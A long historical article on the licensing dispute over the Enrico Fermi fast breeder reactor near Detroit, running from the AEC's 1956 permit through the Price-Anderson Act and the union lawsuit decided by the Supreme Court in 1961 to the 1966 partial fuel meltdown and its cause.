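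When the AEC issued the permit on 4 August, Anderson accused it of "star chamber" proceedings, after the English court notorious for secret trials. In a speech that summer, Patrick McNamara, a Michigan senator, complained of "something approaching outright collusion" between the AEC and PRDC. *50 years since the "We Almost Lost Detroit" partial core meltdown*, by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear (2016), quotes the speech from a 1975 book by John Fuller. Holifield wanted the president to have the permit withdrawn until the Safeguards Committee could make an "unequivocal report assuring the safety of the plant". This test was much stricter than the AEC's, and it would probably have delayed construction for years because some of the committee's members wanted to see a reactor more like PRDC's in operation first.

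The AEC's position collapsed in October. Three labour unions had petitioned against the permit at the end of August, alleging that the AEC had suppressed the letter. While preparing their response, the commissioners learned that Harold Price, who ran the licensing division, had given PRDC a copy in mid-June. Price explained on 8 October that he had seen nothing improper in doing so and had thought the commissioners knew, because a staff paper had outlined the letter's contents.

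Price's action had a practical justification, because PRDC needed to know which experiments the panel wanted, and in July it amended its application to include many of them. But throughout the dispute with Anderson, the AEC had been protecting the confidentiality of a document that the applicant already had. The commissioners decided they had to publish the letter and released it on 9 October. They told the Joint Committee that asking for confidentiality "was a mistake", and Anderson said he was glad to hear it.

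### Candour against public safety

The letter's release did not settle whether anyone outside the AEC should see the Safeguards Committee's reports. In September David Toll, a lawyer on Ramey's staff, had asked for the committee's reports on the two light-water plants that the AEC had approved in May. Fields refused on 5 October, and the commissioners and their staff argued over the question for the next two months.

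Price believed that advisers would write less frankly if they expected publication. Libby feared that highly qualified people would refuse to serve if the public could learn their individual positions. Both also considered the reports working papers, which Price said were "written by technical men for the use of technical men". Strauss was more worried about precedent. He held that advice given inside the executive branch was privileged. He also argued that if Congress could demand reactor reports because they concerned public safety, it could demand reports on weapons tests for the same reason.

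Price also thought that a report would mislead people who read it on its own. His own understanding of the PRDC letter had changed considerably after he talked to his staff and to committee members. He had a point, because the letter did not show how widely the members' confidence in the research programme varied. But the AEC could have dealt with this by publishing an explanation alongside the letter. Vance proposed something similar in October, suggesting that the AEC might issue a statement of its reasons if it ever approved a reactor that the committee had not recommended.

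The claim about candour is harder to judge. Harvey Brooks had told the staff in a closed meeting how far the committee's members differed, and he might well have kept this to himself in a public one. But four members stood by the letter, which had been written in private, when lawyers questioned them at the public hearing of 1957.

Murray wanted the reports published to build public confidence in the power programme, but he was less insistent on this than his disclosure in June might suggest. In October he accepted Price's idea of publishing summaries that named no one, and agreed with Libby that the AEC could decide case by case whether to release even the summaries.

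In July Vance had suggested asking the Joint Committee to keep the PRDC letter off the record, but by 28 November he had completely changed his mind. He now thought that public safety obliged the AEC to treat these reports differently from other internal papers. Many Americans believed the agency was needlessly secretive, he said, and if it withheld the reports, the public "must rely solely on the AEC for a judgment" on whether reactors were safe. This was the strongest argument on his side, because the AEC was also promoting the reactors, and outsiders who doubted its impartiality could not check its judgment without seeing the independent experts' advice.

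In October, Fields had said he saw no reason to publish the Safeguards Committee's opinion if it was only advice. But if the opinion in effect decided whether a reactor got a licence, he thought Congress should establish the committee by law. None of the commissioners took this up. In November, however, Ramey told the AEC's staff that the committee was already "more powerful than any statutory committee".

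When the advisers were finally consulted, McCullough, their chairman, opposed giving the reports to the Joint Committee. He then telephoned the other advisers, who agreed to hand over those Toll had requested, although a majority did not want this to become the custom. Strauss sent the reports and wrote that doing so set no precedent.

Meanwhile, the AEC had adopted a general rule for withholding internal documents. The *Twenty-first Semiannual Report* (Atomic Energy Commission, 1957) lists new rules on the public records of licensing proceedings among the regulations the AEC had issued. The commissioners had approved these rules on 31 October, and one of the ten exceptions covered internal reports and memoranda. The general counsel, William Mitchell, first told Ramey that the exception did not apply to requests from the Joint Committee. A few days later he wrote that it did, unless the commissioners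 or the general manager agreed to release the document. Anderson took this to mean that the AEC would decide which internal documents the Joint Committee could see.

### Toll's study and the AEC's counter-offer

Anderson had ordered the study of licensing soon after the AEC issued the permit. Toll was to examine whether the AEC should hold a public hearing on every reactor application, whether it should publish all its safety reports, and whether Congress should separate regulation from the agency's other work. The AEC tried to prevent a new law on these questions by changing its own procedures.

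Until then the AEC had issued construction permits first and given the public thirty days afterwards to ask for a hearing. On 12 December 1956 the commissioners adopted Mitchell's plan to reverse the order. The AEC would announce that it intended to issue a permit, publish a staff memorandum on the reactor's safety, site and finances, and allow fifteen days for anyone to request a hearing before it acted. In April 1957 the AEC proposed adding the advance notice to its formal rules, according to its *Twenty-second Semiannual Report* (1957). Mitchell admitted advance notice would not satisfy critics who wanted a hearing in every case, but he thought Congress would find it difficult to repeal a compulsory hearing once it was no longer useful.

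The change was an improvement because people could now object before the AEC had committed itself. But it did not give them the independent experts' opinion, because the memorandum came from the licensing staff. The commissioners used the new procedure the same day for two small research and test reactors whose applications the Safeguards Committee had not reviewed. Price assured them that he would consult the committee before the reactors received operating licences.

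Mitchell and Price argued against a separate regulatory agency. They doubted it could recruit good engineers, who would want to work where the research was done. They also expected its staff to lose daily contact with the AEC's laboratories and with specialists in the AEC's other divisions. Someone had to weigh safety against the benefits of the new industry, and they thought one body could do this better than two. They conceded that having one division both regulate and promote the industry exposed the AEC to criticism, and they suggested dividing those tasks between two offices inside the agency. The commissioners postponed even this change until the Joint Committee had finished its study.

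Price ran the division in question, so he had an interest in the answer. But the shortage of experts was real, and Toll found the argument fairly convincing. In his study, ready in March 1957, he called the case against a separate agency "perhaps more persuasive" at the time than it would be once companies were producing atomic power commercially. On the other questions he gave both sides and leaned towards change. He thought more hearings and published reports would make the AEC's reviews more objective and increase public confidence, and he suggested that the law might define the Safeguards Committee's membership and duties.

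Anderson turned these suggestions into a bill on 21 March. It left the division of the AEC for later.

### PRDC's contract money

The Joint Committee could also influence the PRDC project directly, because the AEC needed the committee's authorisation to spend money on it. In the spring of 1957, during the permit hearing, the AEC announced that it had signed a contract with PRDC. The AEC promised up to 4.45 million dollars' worth of research in its facilities, consultants' services and staff training over three years, and waived the charge for nuclear fuel for up to five years. The 4.45 million dollars was about a tenth of what PRDC then expected the reactor to cost.

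The terms were standard for the demonstration programme, and negotiations had begun long before the dispute. The AEC also stated that the contract did not promise PRDC a licence. The timing was still a blunder, because the commissioners were supposed to be deciding with an open mind whether the company should keep its permit, and they had just agreed to help it build. Walter Reuther, the president of the car workers' union, and the unions' lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, complained about this to a Joint Committee subcommittee on 27 June. Reuther asked that all federal money be withheld until someone had built and tested a prototype at a remote site.

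The Joint Committee refused to authorise the first instalment of 1.5 million dollars, though this did not stop construction. Its chairman, Carl Durham, who had succeeded Anderson in January, said the members wanted the safety question resolved first. They authorised the same amount for fast breeder research in the AEC's own laboratories, which was close to what the Safeguards Committee had asked for in 1956. Strauss protested that PRDC had already spent large sums in reliance on the AEC's promise, and that the contract settled nothing about safety. He was right about the contract's wording, but his protest showed how hard it would later be to treat PRDC as an ordinary applicant.

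### The Price-Anderson Act

Anderson still needed a way to get his licensing bill past the AEC's objections, and he found one in a bill on accident liability that the agency badly wanted. Insurers had formed pools that could cover up to 60 million dollars of claims from the public after an accident at a nuclear plant. This was far more than they had offered any other industry, but manufacturers and utilities thought it was not enough. The liability bill, by Anderson and Representative Melvin Price (not the AEC's Harold Price), would have the government pay up to 500 million dollars more per accident and would limit the companies' liability to the combined sum. It had not reached a vote in 1956. At the hearings in March 1957, a General Electric executive said that his company would stop work on Commonwealth Edison's reactor if Congress did not pass the bill.

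The AEC had asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to estimate the harm a major accident might cause. The researchers assumed a reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts near a large body of water, about thirty miles from a major city. In their worst case, half of the radioactive fission products escaped, killing up to 3,400 people, injuring 43,000 and causing about seven billion dollars of damage. The insurance and the government's payment together would have covered 8% of the cost of that damage.

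Nobody knew how likely such an accident was. Some experts refused to give a number. Others put the chance of a major release outside the containment at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, but the researchers warned that these figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact". The Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that all the experts agreed the probability was "exceedingly low". The experts were relying on judgment, since no large power reactor had yet run long enough to test this.

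Anderson persuaded his colleagues to add his licensing provisions to the indemnity bill. Both insurance pools and General Electric supported them, and the only apparent opposition came from the AEC. Fields listed its objections for the commissioners in May. The provisions would reduce the AEC's authority over the Safeguards Committee. Publishing the committee's reports would burden its part-time members, take time from their work on safety standards and perhaps make them less frank, and compulsory hearings would delay licences. Fields still advised the commissioners to support the whole bill, and they did, because they wanted the indemnity more than they disliked the licensing provisions.

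President Eisenhower signed it on 2 September 1957. The table compares its licensing rules with what the AEC had done before.

| | Summer 1956 | AEC's own changes, from December 1956 | Act of September 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Committee | Created by the AEC | No change | Established by law, with up to fifteen members |
| Its review of an application | Usual practice | Usual practice, but omitted for two small reactors at the construction stage | Required for every power or test reactor |
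| Its reports | Internal | Internal, with exceptions for Congress | Public, apart from classified material |
| Public hearing | On request, after the AEC issued a permit | On request, before the AEC issued a permit | Required on every power or test reactor application |
| Effect of an adverse report | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only |

### What Congress left alone

During the House debate, Holifield proposed that an adverse report from the Safeguards Committee should bar the AEC from issuing a licence, which he said "would give the Reactor Committee some teeth". The House overwhelmingly rejected his amendment. It had trouble keeping a quorum, and most of the members present followed the Joint Committee's recommendation.

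His amendment might not have stopped PRDC's permit even if it had been law in 1956, because the panel had made no recommendation on construction. The House would have had to decide whether "we cannot yet tell" counted as an adverse report. A veto might also have changed what the members wrote. Brooks wanted the commissioners to weigh the hazard against the national interest, but members with the power to stop a project would have had to weigh the two themselves.

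The Act made it much harder to overrule the committee quietly. Under the new rules, Governor Williams could have read the PRDC letter, and the AEC would have had to hold a hearing before it granted the permit. Strauss, Vance and Libby could still have voted as they did. The Act did not cancel PRDC's permit, but the company would need a public report from the committee when it applied to operate the reactor.

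The committee has remained an adviser. In the foreword to its 1985 compilation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the committee had held the same advisory role for more than thirty years and that its meetings had been open to the public since 1973.

The AEC continued to both promote and regulate nuclear power for another seventeen years, long after Toll's argument about a shortage of experts had weakened. Congress divided the agency in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. On 19 January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and the new Energy Research and Development Administration took over reactor development.

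## The unions' challenge and the courts, 1956 to 1961

The 1957 Act changed the rules for future reactors but left PRDC's permit in force, so opponents of the project had to challenge the permit itself. Three labour unions had already begun to do so. On 31 August 1956 they sent the AEC identical petitions asking for a public hearing on the reactor's safety, PRDC's finances and whether the AEC had acted legally. They also asked the AEC to suspend the permit until the hearing was over. The unions belonged to the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, and represented electrical, paper and car workers, many of them around Detroit and Toledo.

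### Why the unions acted

The idea came partly from Congress. On 4 August, the day the AEC issued the permit, Anderson, Holifield and Ramey met Leo Goodman, who worked on atomic energy for the AFL-CIO. Mazuzan and Walker describe the options they discussed. Legal action by the Joint Committee looked unrealistic and was probably illegal. Holifield suggested a picket line at the groundbreaking, but Goodman said it would break federal labour law. They hoped Governor Williams might sue, but he never did. That left the unions, and Ramey promised them informal technical help from the Joint Committee's staff if they took the case. Anderson then approached Walter Reuther of the car workers' union.

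It was an election year, and the unions, traditional allies of the Democrats, had supported the defeated Gore-Holifield bill. Donald Montgomery, a union official, urged Reuther to act, arguing that the permit showed Strauss would relax safety requirements "simply to prove his ideological point" about private enterprise. The Safeguards Committee had written that it was impossible to say whether the data would be ready in time, but Montgomery took its letter as proof that the plant was "years away" from being demonstrably safe.

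In public Reuther played all this down. He said it would be tragic to drag a safety question into the quarrel over public and private power, and that if the reactor proved safe it "has our blessing". Montgomery's memo strongly suggests that the quarrel played some part. But Reuther's support for atomic energy was genuine, and he and other union officials repeated it throughout the case. They wanted more reactors, preferably built by the government, but wanted a prototype of this one first.

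### The AEC reviews its own decision

Nobody had intervened in an AEC licensing case before. On 8 October 1956 the commissioners granted the hearing but, with Murray dissenting, refused to suspend the permit. PRDC went on building throughout the case, so this refusal may have affected the outcome more than any of the later testimony.

The AEC could have heard the objections before it voted, because its rules of March 1956 allowed it to announce a permit in advance or hold a hearing first. When the staff proposed these rules, they pointed out that advance notice would tell potential opponents what they had to answer. But the staff didn't present either option to the commissioners when PRDC's permit came up in August.

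The commissioners were now reviewing their own decision. They borrowed a hearing examiner, Jay Kyle, from the Federal Communications Commission to take the evidence, but would decide the case themselves. They also set up a "separated staff" to represent the agency at the hearing, apart from the staff who would advise them on the decision. Harold Price thought this group should build a record in support of the August decision. William Mitchell, the general counsel, thought it should take no position. Under the compromise in December, the group would bring out any relevant facts the other parties had missed.

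Price did more damage with a letter of 14 December to all AEC employees and consultants. He told employees not to testify voluntarily except for the AEC. Consultants could volunteer, but he warned that doing so might break the conflict-of-interest laws and could lead to criminal prosecution. Benjamin Sigal, the unions' chief lawyer, objected that those laws covered claims against the government for money or property, which the unions were not making. On 25 January the general manager, Kenneth Fields, explained that the warning applied only to matters on which a consultant had worked for the AEC, but the hearing had already begun. Few experts could risk offending the agency that controlled almost all the country's nuclear work, and none testified voluntarily for the unions.

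The unions had more success in getting documents. They asked for seventy-three classified papers they thought relevant, although three of their four lawyers had no security clearance and refused to apply for it. The commissioners rejected the demand, but the staff's review of the papers led the AEC to declassify fifty-eight of them in whole or in part. Twelve of the other fifteen contained British information. After this, the complaints about secrecy mostly died down.

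### The hearing of 1957

The hearing opened in Washington on 8 January 1957 and continued, with long breaks, until 7 August. PRDC called seven witnesses, the AEC's staff six and the unions four. Reporters crowded the room on the first day, but nearly all had left by the summer. Mazuzan and Walker regret this, because the public had never before been able to hear leading experts discuss the safety of fast reactors.

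Hans Bethe, PRDC's best-known witness, had new findings on the oscillator experiments that the panel had asked for. He testified that if the reactor had an instability at, say, 300 megawatts of heat, tests at 50 to 100 megawatts would reveal it well in advance. PRDC could therefore check the finished reactor for instability without triggering it. But under Sigal's questioning, he agreed that somebody first had to find out what caused the positive temperature coefficient in EBR-I.

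Mazuzan and Walker count Manson Benedict among the Safeguards Committee members who opposed the permit in 1956. Benedict had read Bethe's testimony before he wrote his own, and he accepted that low-power tests could safely show the limits of stable operation. But he could not yet conclude that PRDC's design was free of EBR-I's defect, and he wanted to postpone such tests until researchers had explained the Idaho accident and shown that the method worked on fast reactors. He and Bethe agreed on the physics and on the main gap in the evidence, but differed on how much PRDC's reactor should be used to fill it.

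Sigal also asked four other members of the panel whether they still agreed with the letter of 6 June 1956 and whether the experiments could be finished before the reactor was. All four, Rogers McCullough, Harvey Brooks, Donald Rogers and Mark Mills, stood by the letter, although by then the permit was several months old and McCullough had a post in the AEC's licensing division. They also said that more information was now available and that the experimental work was making progress. Sigal fairly concluded that the panel's warning was still valid, but the AEC could equally reply that the work the panel had asked for was under way.

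Sigal spent five days on PRDC's finances. Ernest Acker, the head of its finance committee, put the cost at 43.2 million dollars. To cover this, PRDC had pledges of 23.5 million from its member companies, a bank loan of 15 million, and research and equipment worth 7 million from its design group. Acker conceded that the design group's members decided each year how much to pay, and that PRDC's members could leave whenever they liked. This also mattered for safety, because a company short of money may be tempted to economise on tests.

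### "For the purposes of this provisional construction permit"

The AEC took another sixteen months to decide. Sigal wanted Strauss disqualified for prejudging the case, citing his speech at the groundbreaking and his defence of the AEC's research contract with PRDC. Strauss stood aside, and his term ended in June 1958. Libby was ill for the oral argument and withdrew as well, and Eisenhower had not reappointed Murray. Harold Vance was the only commissioner from the 1956 vote who took part in the decision. The other two who decided the case, John Floberg and John Graham, were both lawyers by training. In August 1958 Sigal complained to the new chairman, John McCone, that construction was "going on apace" while the unions waited.

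On 10 December 1958 the three commissioners upheld the permit and required PRDC to report on the safety research every three months and on its finances every six. Vance and Floberg promised that PRDC would get no operating licence until the Commission was satisfied on the questions the Safeguards Committee had raised. But they read the committee's letter as meaning only that the knowledge of 1956 "would not support an absolute guarantee" of safety. The committee had written that there was too little information to give assurance, which is a lower standard than an absolute guarantee, something no reactor could ever have.

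The unions' lawyers closely examined the wording of the decision. Finding 22 was supposed to meet the AEC's own test for issuing a permit on incomplete information. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), Justice William Brennan of the U.S. Supreme Court called the finding central to the case and quoted both versions of it.

| Text | What the AEC needed or claimed to have reasonable assurance of |
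|---|---|
| Regulation 50.35 | A reactor of the general type proposed "can be constructed and operated" at the site without undue risk to the public |
| Finding 22, December 1958 | Such a reactor "can be constructed and will be able to be operated" there without undue risk |
| Finding 22, May 1959 | "For the purposes of this provisional construction permit", such a reactor "can be constructed and operated" there without undue risk |

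Sigal objected that "will be able to be operated" was a forecast, while the regulation required a finding about the present. The AEC's separated staff called this a quibble but had no objection to using the regulation's exact words. The commissioners used them in their final decision of 26 May 1959, and added the eight words about the provisional permit to make clear they were promising nothing about an operating licence. The revision gave the unions a better argument than Sigal's objection, because they could now say that the AEC had made no real finding on safety.

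The commissioners acknowledged that nobody had "positively established" that a fast breeder of this type and size could run without a credible possibility of releasing large amounts of radioactive material. They expected research to settle the point before the reactor was finished. They also said that an operating licence would require more assurance than the permit had.

### How firm must the first finding be?

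Both sides agreed that the AEC had to make a finding about the safety of operating the reactor before it let PRDC build it. They disagreed about whether this finding had to be as firm as the one required before PRDC could run the reactor. The Act was ambiguous on this point. Its section on applications required a finding of "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" for an operating licence, but its section on construction permits contained no safety standard of its own.

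In 1956 Brooks confidently forecast that the experiments would succeed. The AEC read the law as allowing a forecast like his to justify a permit, but the unions read it as requiring a decision based on what the evidence already showed.

The unions took the case to the federal appeals court in Washington in July 1959, and on 10 June 1960 it ruled for them two to one. In *International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers v. United States*, Edgerton (1960), writing for himself and David Bazelon, held that the Act required the same finding at both steps. He relied heavily on a 1954 Senate exchange. Hubert Humphrey had proposed an amendment to stop the AEC from issuing construction permits before it had completed the procedures for a licence. He feared that once a company had spent its capital, the AEC would be under pressure to let it operate. Bourke Hickenlooper, who was managing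 the bill, assured him that a permit and a licence were "equivalent", and Humphrey withdrew the amendment.

Edgerton then wrote that, with the added phrase in Finding 22, the AEC had found only that safe operation was likely enough to justify a provisional permit, not that the reactor could operate safely. He conceded that the AEC's policy argument had some force, since PRDC would save several years by building and doing research at the same time. But the possible harm was so great that he thought the court should resolve any doubt about the law, or about the AEC's findings, "on the side of safety".

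Edgerton also objected to the site at Lagoona Beach. About 31,300 people lived within ten miles of it, and just over two million within thirty. He thought Congress could not have meant a reactor to expose so many people to a possible disaster without "compelling reasons", and the AEC had given none. In a footnote he quoted the AEC's answer on the prototype that Brooks and Reuther had wanted at a remote site. The commissioners had written that nobody had shown it to be necessary, but that they would have to reconsider if the research on meltdowns proved inconclusive.

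*Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, said the ruling made the findings for the two steps "identical". A spokesman for the car workers said it showed that the AEC must not disregard the scientists on the Safeguards Committee. That was a generous reading, since Edgerton based his ruling on the Act and the AEC's findings, not on the committee's letter.

Warren Burger, who later became chief justice, dissented. He argued that the court had no reason to consider the safety of operation yet, because the AEC had only allowed PRDC to build the reactor. He also argued that the AEC had to be free to go step by step when there was so much scientific uncertainty. He accused his colleagues of taking over the decision about the site, which Congress had given to the AEC.

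### The Supreme Court reverses

According to Mazuzan and Walker, the appeals court told PRDC to stop construction within fifteen days. The company obtained a stay and kept building. The AEC also had reason to worry about other companies' reactors, because it had given them provisional permits in the same way. On 14 November 1960, the U.S. Supreme Court granted PRDC's request for review in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* but limited the review to two questions.

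On 12 June 1961 the justices ruled for the AEC and PRDC by seven votes to two. Brennan, writing for the majority, found two steps in the Act and a different test for each in the AEC's regulation. The AEC made the first finding on incomplete information, and only about the "general type" of reactor, while the second finding concerned the final design. He thought the difference had a practical purpose, because engineers might solve today's problems "in the very process of construction itself". In his view, the added words in Finding 22 described the kind of proceeding and did not weaken the finding. As for the site, neither the Act nor the regulations mentioned "compelling reasons".

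Brennan read the exchange between Humphrey and Hickenlooper as about procedure, such as public notice and hearings, not about how much the AEC had to know. Neither court's reading is fully convincing.

Humphrey's stated fear was about money already spent. Better notice of hearings would not have addressed that fear, which favours Edgerton. But the Act plainly listed conditions that a company still had to meet after it finished building, including a finding that the reactor would operate in line with the Act. Those conditions would mean little if the permit had already settled the matter.

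The majority also made a weaker argument. Brennan took the Joint Committee's failure to object to the two-step procedure as approval by Congress, though he admitted that reading meaning into inaction was often "shaky business". In a letter to Archibald Cox, the solicitor general, who argued the government's case, Senator Anderson had already protested that the committee had muted its criticism only because the case was in court. Cox replied that, if he remembered correctly, the committee's staff director, Ramey, had told him Congress would have to amend the Act if the Court struck down the procedure. If so, Ramey wanted to keep the procedure, whatever Anderson thought of how the AEC had used it for PRDC.

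Brennan also wrote in the opinion that the containment could withstand an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT, which was larger than any expert witness thought at all likely. In March 1956 PRDC's physicist had calculated an explosion of five tons for one of his imaginary accidents. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because the physicist was working out what such an accident would do, while the witnesses were judging what was likely. But Brennan's figure is reassuring only if the witnesses judged the likelihood correctly.

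### Money already spent

The unions predicted that sunk costs would influence the AEC, though in theory money that cannot be recovered should not affect later decisions. They told the commissioners that once a company had put so much money into a reactor, there would always be "irresistible pressure" to let it run. Edgerton largely agreed. PRDC put its costs at 44 million dollars, and he wrote that if it spent such sums without assurance of safety, the pressure to let the reactor operate "will be great and may be irresistible".

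William Douglas, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court with Hugo Black, wrote that after a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He attributed this to the agency's own interests as well as a wish to save the investment: "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" He called the majority's reading of the Act "a light-hearted approach" to an extremely dangerous process.

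The commissioners had told the unions in May 1959 that PRDC had known "since before the first shovel of dirt was moved" that its permit was provisional, and that it was taking the financial risk "with its eyes wide open". They called the idea that this could produce pressure "quite absurd". Brennan repeated the point that PRDC knew the risk, and there is good evidence for it. In 1954 a representative of PRDC's predecessor had complained to Congress that under the bill a company might build a reactor and then be refused permission to run it, but Congress left the bill unchanged.

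Burger replied that he could not believe commissioners under oath would allow a dangerous reactor to run because rich companies had put 40 or 50 million dollars into "brick, mortar and steel". If PRDC ended up with a useless reactor, he considered that a normal cost of research. He added that the courts could still step in if the AEC failed in its duty. He conceded that in a mature industry, such as broadcasting, a large investment might have "a subtle influence" on a licensing decision.

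PRDC had accepted the risk, so a refusal would not have been unfair to the company. That does much less to answer Douglas, who was worried about what the AEC itself would want. The AEC had chosen this reactor for its demonstration programme, and Strauss had already used PRDC's spending as an argument in the dispute over its research contract. The commissioners later called this kind of reasoning absurd, though Strauss had not used it in a licensing decision.

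The problem can also arise without any weakness of character. Refusing the permit in 1956 would have saved most of the 44 million dollars. Refusing a licence for the finished plant would have saved none of it, and the country would have lost the plant as well. An official who honestly weighed benefits against risks could therefore accept a risk at the licensing stage that he would have rejected at the permit stage. The AEC and PRDC conceded that the law forbade the Commission to consider the investment when deciding on the licence, but it is hard to check whether officials have disregarded it.

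Bethe's oscillator tests were meant for the finished reactor, so PRDC could not have supplied the results before building it. The unions' remedy, a rule requiring firm proof before construction, would in practice have meant building a prototype elsewhere and waiting several years. Reuther and some members of the panel were willing to accept that.

Brennan relied instead on the checks still to come. The 1957 Act required a public report from the Safeguards Committee and a hearing before PRDC could operate the reactor. The unions could appear at that hearing and then go back to court. Even with a licence, PRDC would have to raise the power in stages, with a public hearing at each.

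### What the Court left undecided

The justices ruled that the AEC had made the kind of finding the law required at the first step of licensing, and Brennan noted that the unions did not deny that substantial evidence supported it. The Court did not decide whether the reactor was safe, a question the AEC would face when PRDC applied for its operating licence.

The Court also did not decide whether the AEC had been wise to go ahead in 1956 despite the panel's doubts. The unions had asked the courts to review only the final order of May 1959, so the justices did not review the vote of 1 August 1956. Brennan described the Safeguards Committee's report as "at best noncommittal" about the reactor's probable safety, but did not discuss how much weight the commissioners should have given it.

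Cox had explained the limits of the case to Anderson before the ruling. He wrote that the Act required the AEC to settle disputed questions of safety and gave the courts no power to second-guess it. The AEC could therefore make mistakes "which no one else can correct", and a bad enough mistake could end in tragedy. He still thought Congress had been right to expect fewer such mistakes from the AEC than from a court.

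## What happened to the reactor, 1961 to 1975

After winning in the Supreme Court, PRDC still needed an operating licence, and the 1957 Act first required a public report from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. On 11 October 1962 the committee told the AEC that a "considerable body of data" gathered since 1956 had removed the reservations in its two earlier letters. It approved operation at up to 1 megawatt of heat, 0.5% of the 200 megawatts PRDC wanted to reach.

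### What the research had settled

Argonne's analysts had traced the EBR-I meltdown to bowed fuel elements, according to *Proving the Principle*, Idaho National Laboratory's history of the site. By 1962 Argonne had run the reactor with two more cores. The committee also drew on two fast reactors abroad, Dounreay in Britain and BR-5 in the Soviet Union. It said it now had a "more accurate and reassuring evaluation" of the temperature coefficients, the Doppler effect, distortion of the core and the containment.

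It gave no figures for any of these. The two-page letter was followed by three pages of references, so outsiders could see what the committee had used but not how much weight it gave each study. One reference was a containment study of October 1957. In *Containment Study of the Enrico Fermi Fast Breeder Reactor Plant*, apparently the same work, engineers considered a burst of energy as violent as 1,000 pounds of TNT, the figure that Justice Brennan later cited. They calculated that the plant could contain the shock waves and the fragments from around the core, but that the blast could launch the rotating shield plug, the heavy lid over the reactor, upwards. They called this a serious hazard and recommended a change to reduce it. In 1962 the committee thought PRDC could do without a protective dome over the plug, among other parts, at 1 megawatt, though not necessarily at high power.

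For full power, the committee relied on a forecast that there was "reasonable assurance" PRDC's programme would produce the information needed for 200 megawatts. The Commission had reasoned similarly in 1956, but this time the next step was much smaller, and a reactor running at 1 megawatt builds up far less radioactive material than one at full power.

Commissioner Vance had predicted that research would answer the panel's questions before the reactor ran, and by the committee's account it did. The panel's main doubt, whether the answers would come in time, was also reasonable. PRDC had hoped to start the reactor in 1959 or 1960, but swelling fuel pins and graphite shielding that reacted with sodium delayed the first chain reaction until 23 August 1963. Many of the reports in the committee's references date from 1959 to 1961. If PRDC had kept to its schedule, the AEC would have had to judge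 a finished reactor without much of this evidence. The committee also did not name EBR-II among the reactors that had supplied operating experience, although in 1956 it had regarded that project as the best source.

The unions used the second chance that Brennan had promised them, and on 11 December 1962 Walter Reuther asked the AEC to delay the hearing on the operating licence. The next day, before PRDC had loaded any fuel, hot sodium escaped at the plant and caught fire. The AEC still granted a provisional licence, and PRDC began the final fuel loading in July 1963.

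### Warnings in the summer of 1966

PRDC tested the reactor at under 1 megawatt until the end of 1965. According to *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (Costello, 1968), a monthly report by the project's engineers, the AEC issued the licence for 200 megawatts on 17 December 1965, and the operators reached 20 megawatts in January 1966, 67 in April and 100 in July. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had approved the full 200 megawatts in November 1964, as it recalled in its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969), so the reactor was running with the committee's approval when the fuel melted.

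*Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) describes the early signs of trouble. Lochbaum directed the nuclear safety programme of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. In June 1966, temperature sensors showed sodium leaving one fuel assembly 20 to 25% hotter than it left others. During a sixty-hour run at half power in early August, the readings were 40 to 47% above the rest.

The staff suspected either the fuel or the thermocouples. They shut the reactor down, moved four of the hot assemblies to other positions in the core, and started up again on 4 October. This was a sensible way to find a bad fuel assembly, because the high reading should move with it. But a blockage underneath the core could be mistaken for a faulty thermocouple, since both would stay in place when the fuel moved.

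In *Meltdown Proof*, Lochbaum (2013) called the procedure trial and error and argued that a proper investigation that summer could have prevented the accident. He wrote with hindsight, but his criticism is fair because the temperatures were so far from normal.

### The fuel melts

On 5 October the operators raised the power slowly. *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work on the Enrico Fermi Reactor* (Tashimo, 1970) reports that they noticed three things at 31 megawatts. The control rods, which absorb neutrons, were further out of the core than normal for that power. Several assemblies had abnormally high outlet temperatures, and a detector had picked up a small amount of fission products.

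At 3:09 p.m. the radiation monitors in the building's exhaust ducts set off an alarm, and dampers automatically sealed the ducts. Monitors in four other areas of the plant also gave high readings. The operators shut the reactor down. Nobody was injured, and no hazardous amount of radiation escaped.

Accounts of the power level differ. Lochbaum gave it as 50% in 2013, and Touran, a nuclear engineer, gave about 30% in 2022. Tashimo gives 31 megawatts, about 15% of the licensed 200, which agrees with Lochbaum's later article. The reactor had run at 50% that summer, so Lochbaum's 2013 figure may come from those runs.

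Parts of two neighbouring assemblies, M-098 and M-127, had melted. Lochbaum puts the melted share at nearly 40% of one and about 25% of the other. Calculations and laboratory tests after the accident indicated that the two assemblies had lost about 97% of their coolant flow. The melting also explained why the control rods had to come further out to keep the power up, since some of the fuel no longer contributed to the chain reaction.

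The AEC had a preliminary report on the damage within seven weeks. Felton (1979), answering a records request on behalf of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, listed it among papers sent with a letter to Senator Hart on 21 November 1966. Finding the cause took much longer. The engineers removed the fuel one assembly at a time because they did not know how the melted fuel was arranged, and moving it might start another chain reaction. Then they drained sodium until they could see the bottom of the vessel.

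On 11 September 1967 the engineers found a crumpled object in the chamber beneath the core, where the sodium entered. Press reports suggested that a builder had left a beer can in the reactor. To remove the object, the engineers built remote-controlled tools that reached forty feet down, and practised using them in a mock-up. In late January 1968 they tentatively identified it as one of six zirconium plates, each about a millimetre thick. Costello reported that in February a mirror they were using to inspect another part broke off inside the reactor.

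### A plate added for safety

The six plates covered a steel cone that helped turn the incoming sodium upwards into the core. Lochbaum writes that, late in the project, someone worried that fuel from a meltdown would run to the bottom and collect into a new critical mass. The cone would spread the molten fuel out, and the zirconium plates would protect the cone because zirconium has a higher melting point than steel. Touran dates the installation to 1959.

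Two plates later broke loose, probably because the sodium flow tore them from their screws. One apparently lodged at the edge of the core's support structure. The other came to rest against the underside of the core and partly blocked the inlets of four adjacent assemblies, which caused a meltdown. The plates were meant to limit the damage from a meltdown if coolant flow was lost completely. PRDC decided that such a loss could not happen, so it removed the remaining plates and did not replace them.

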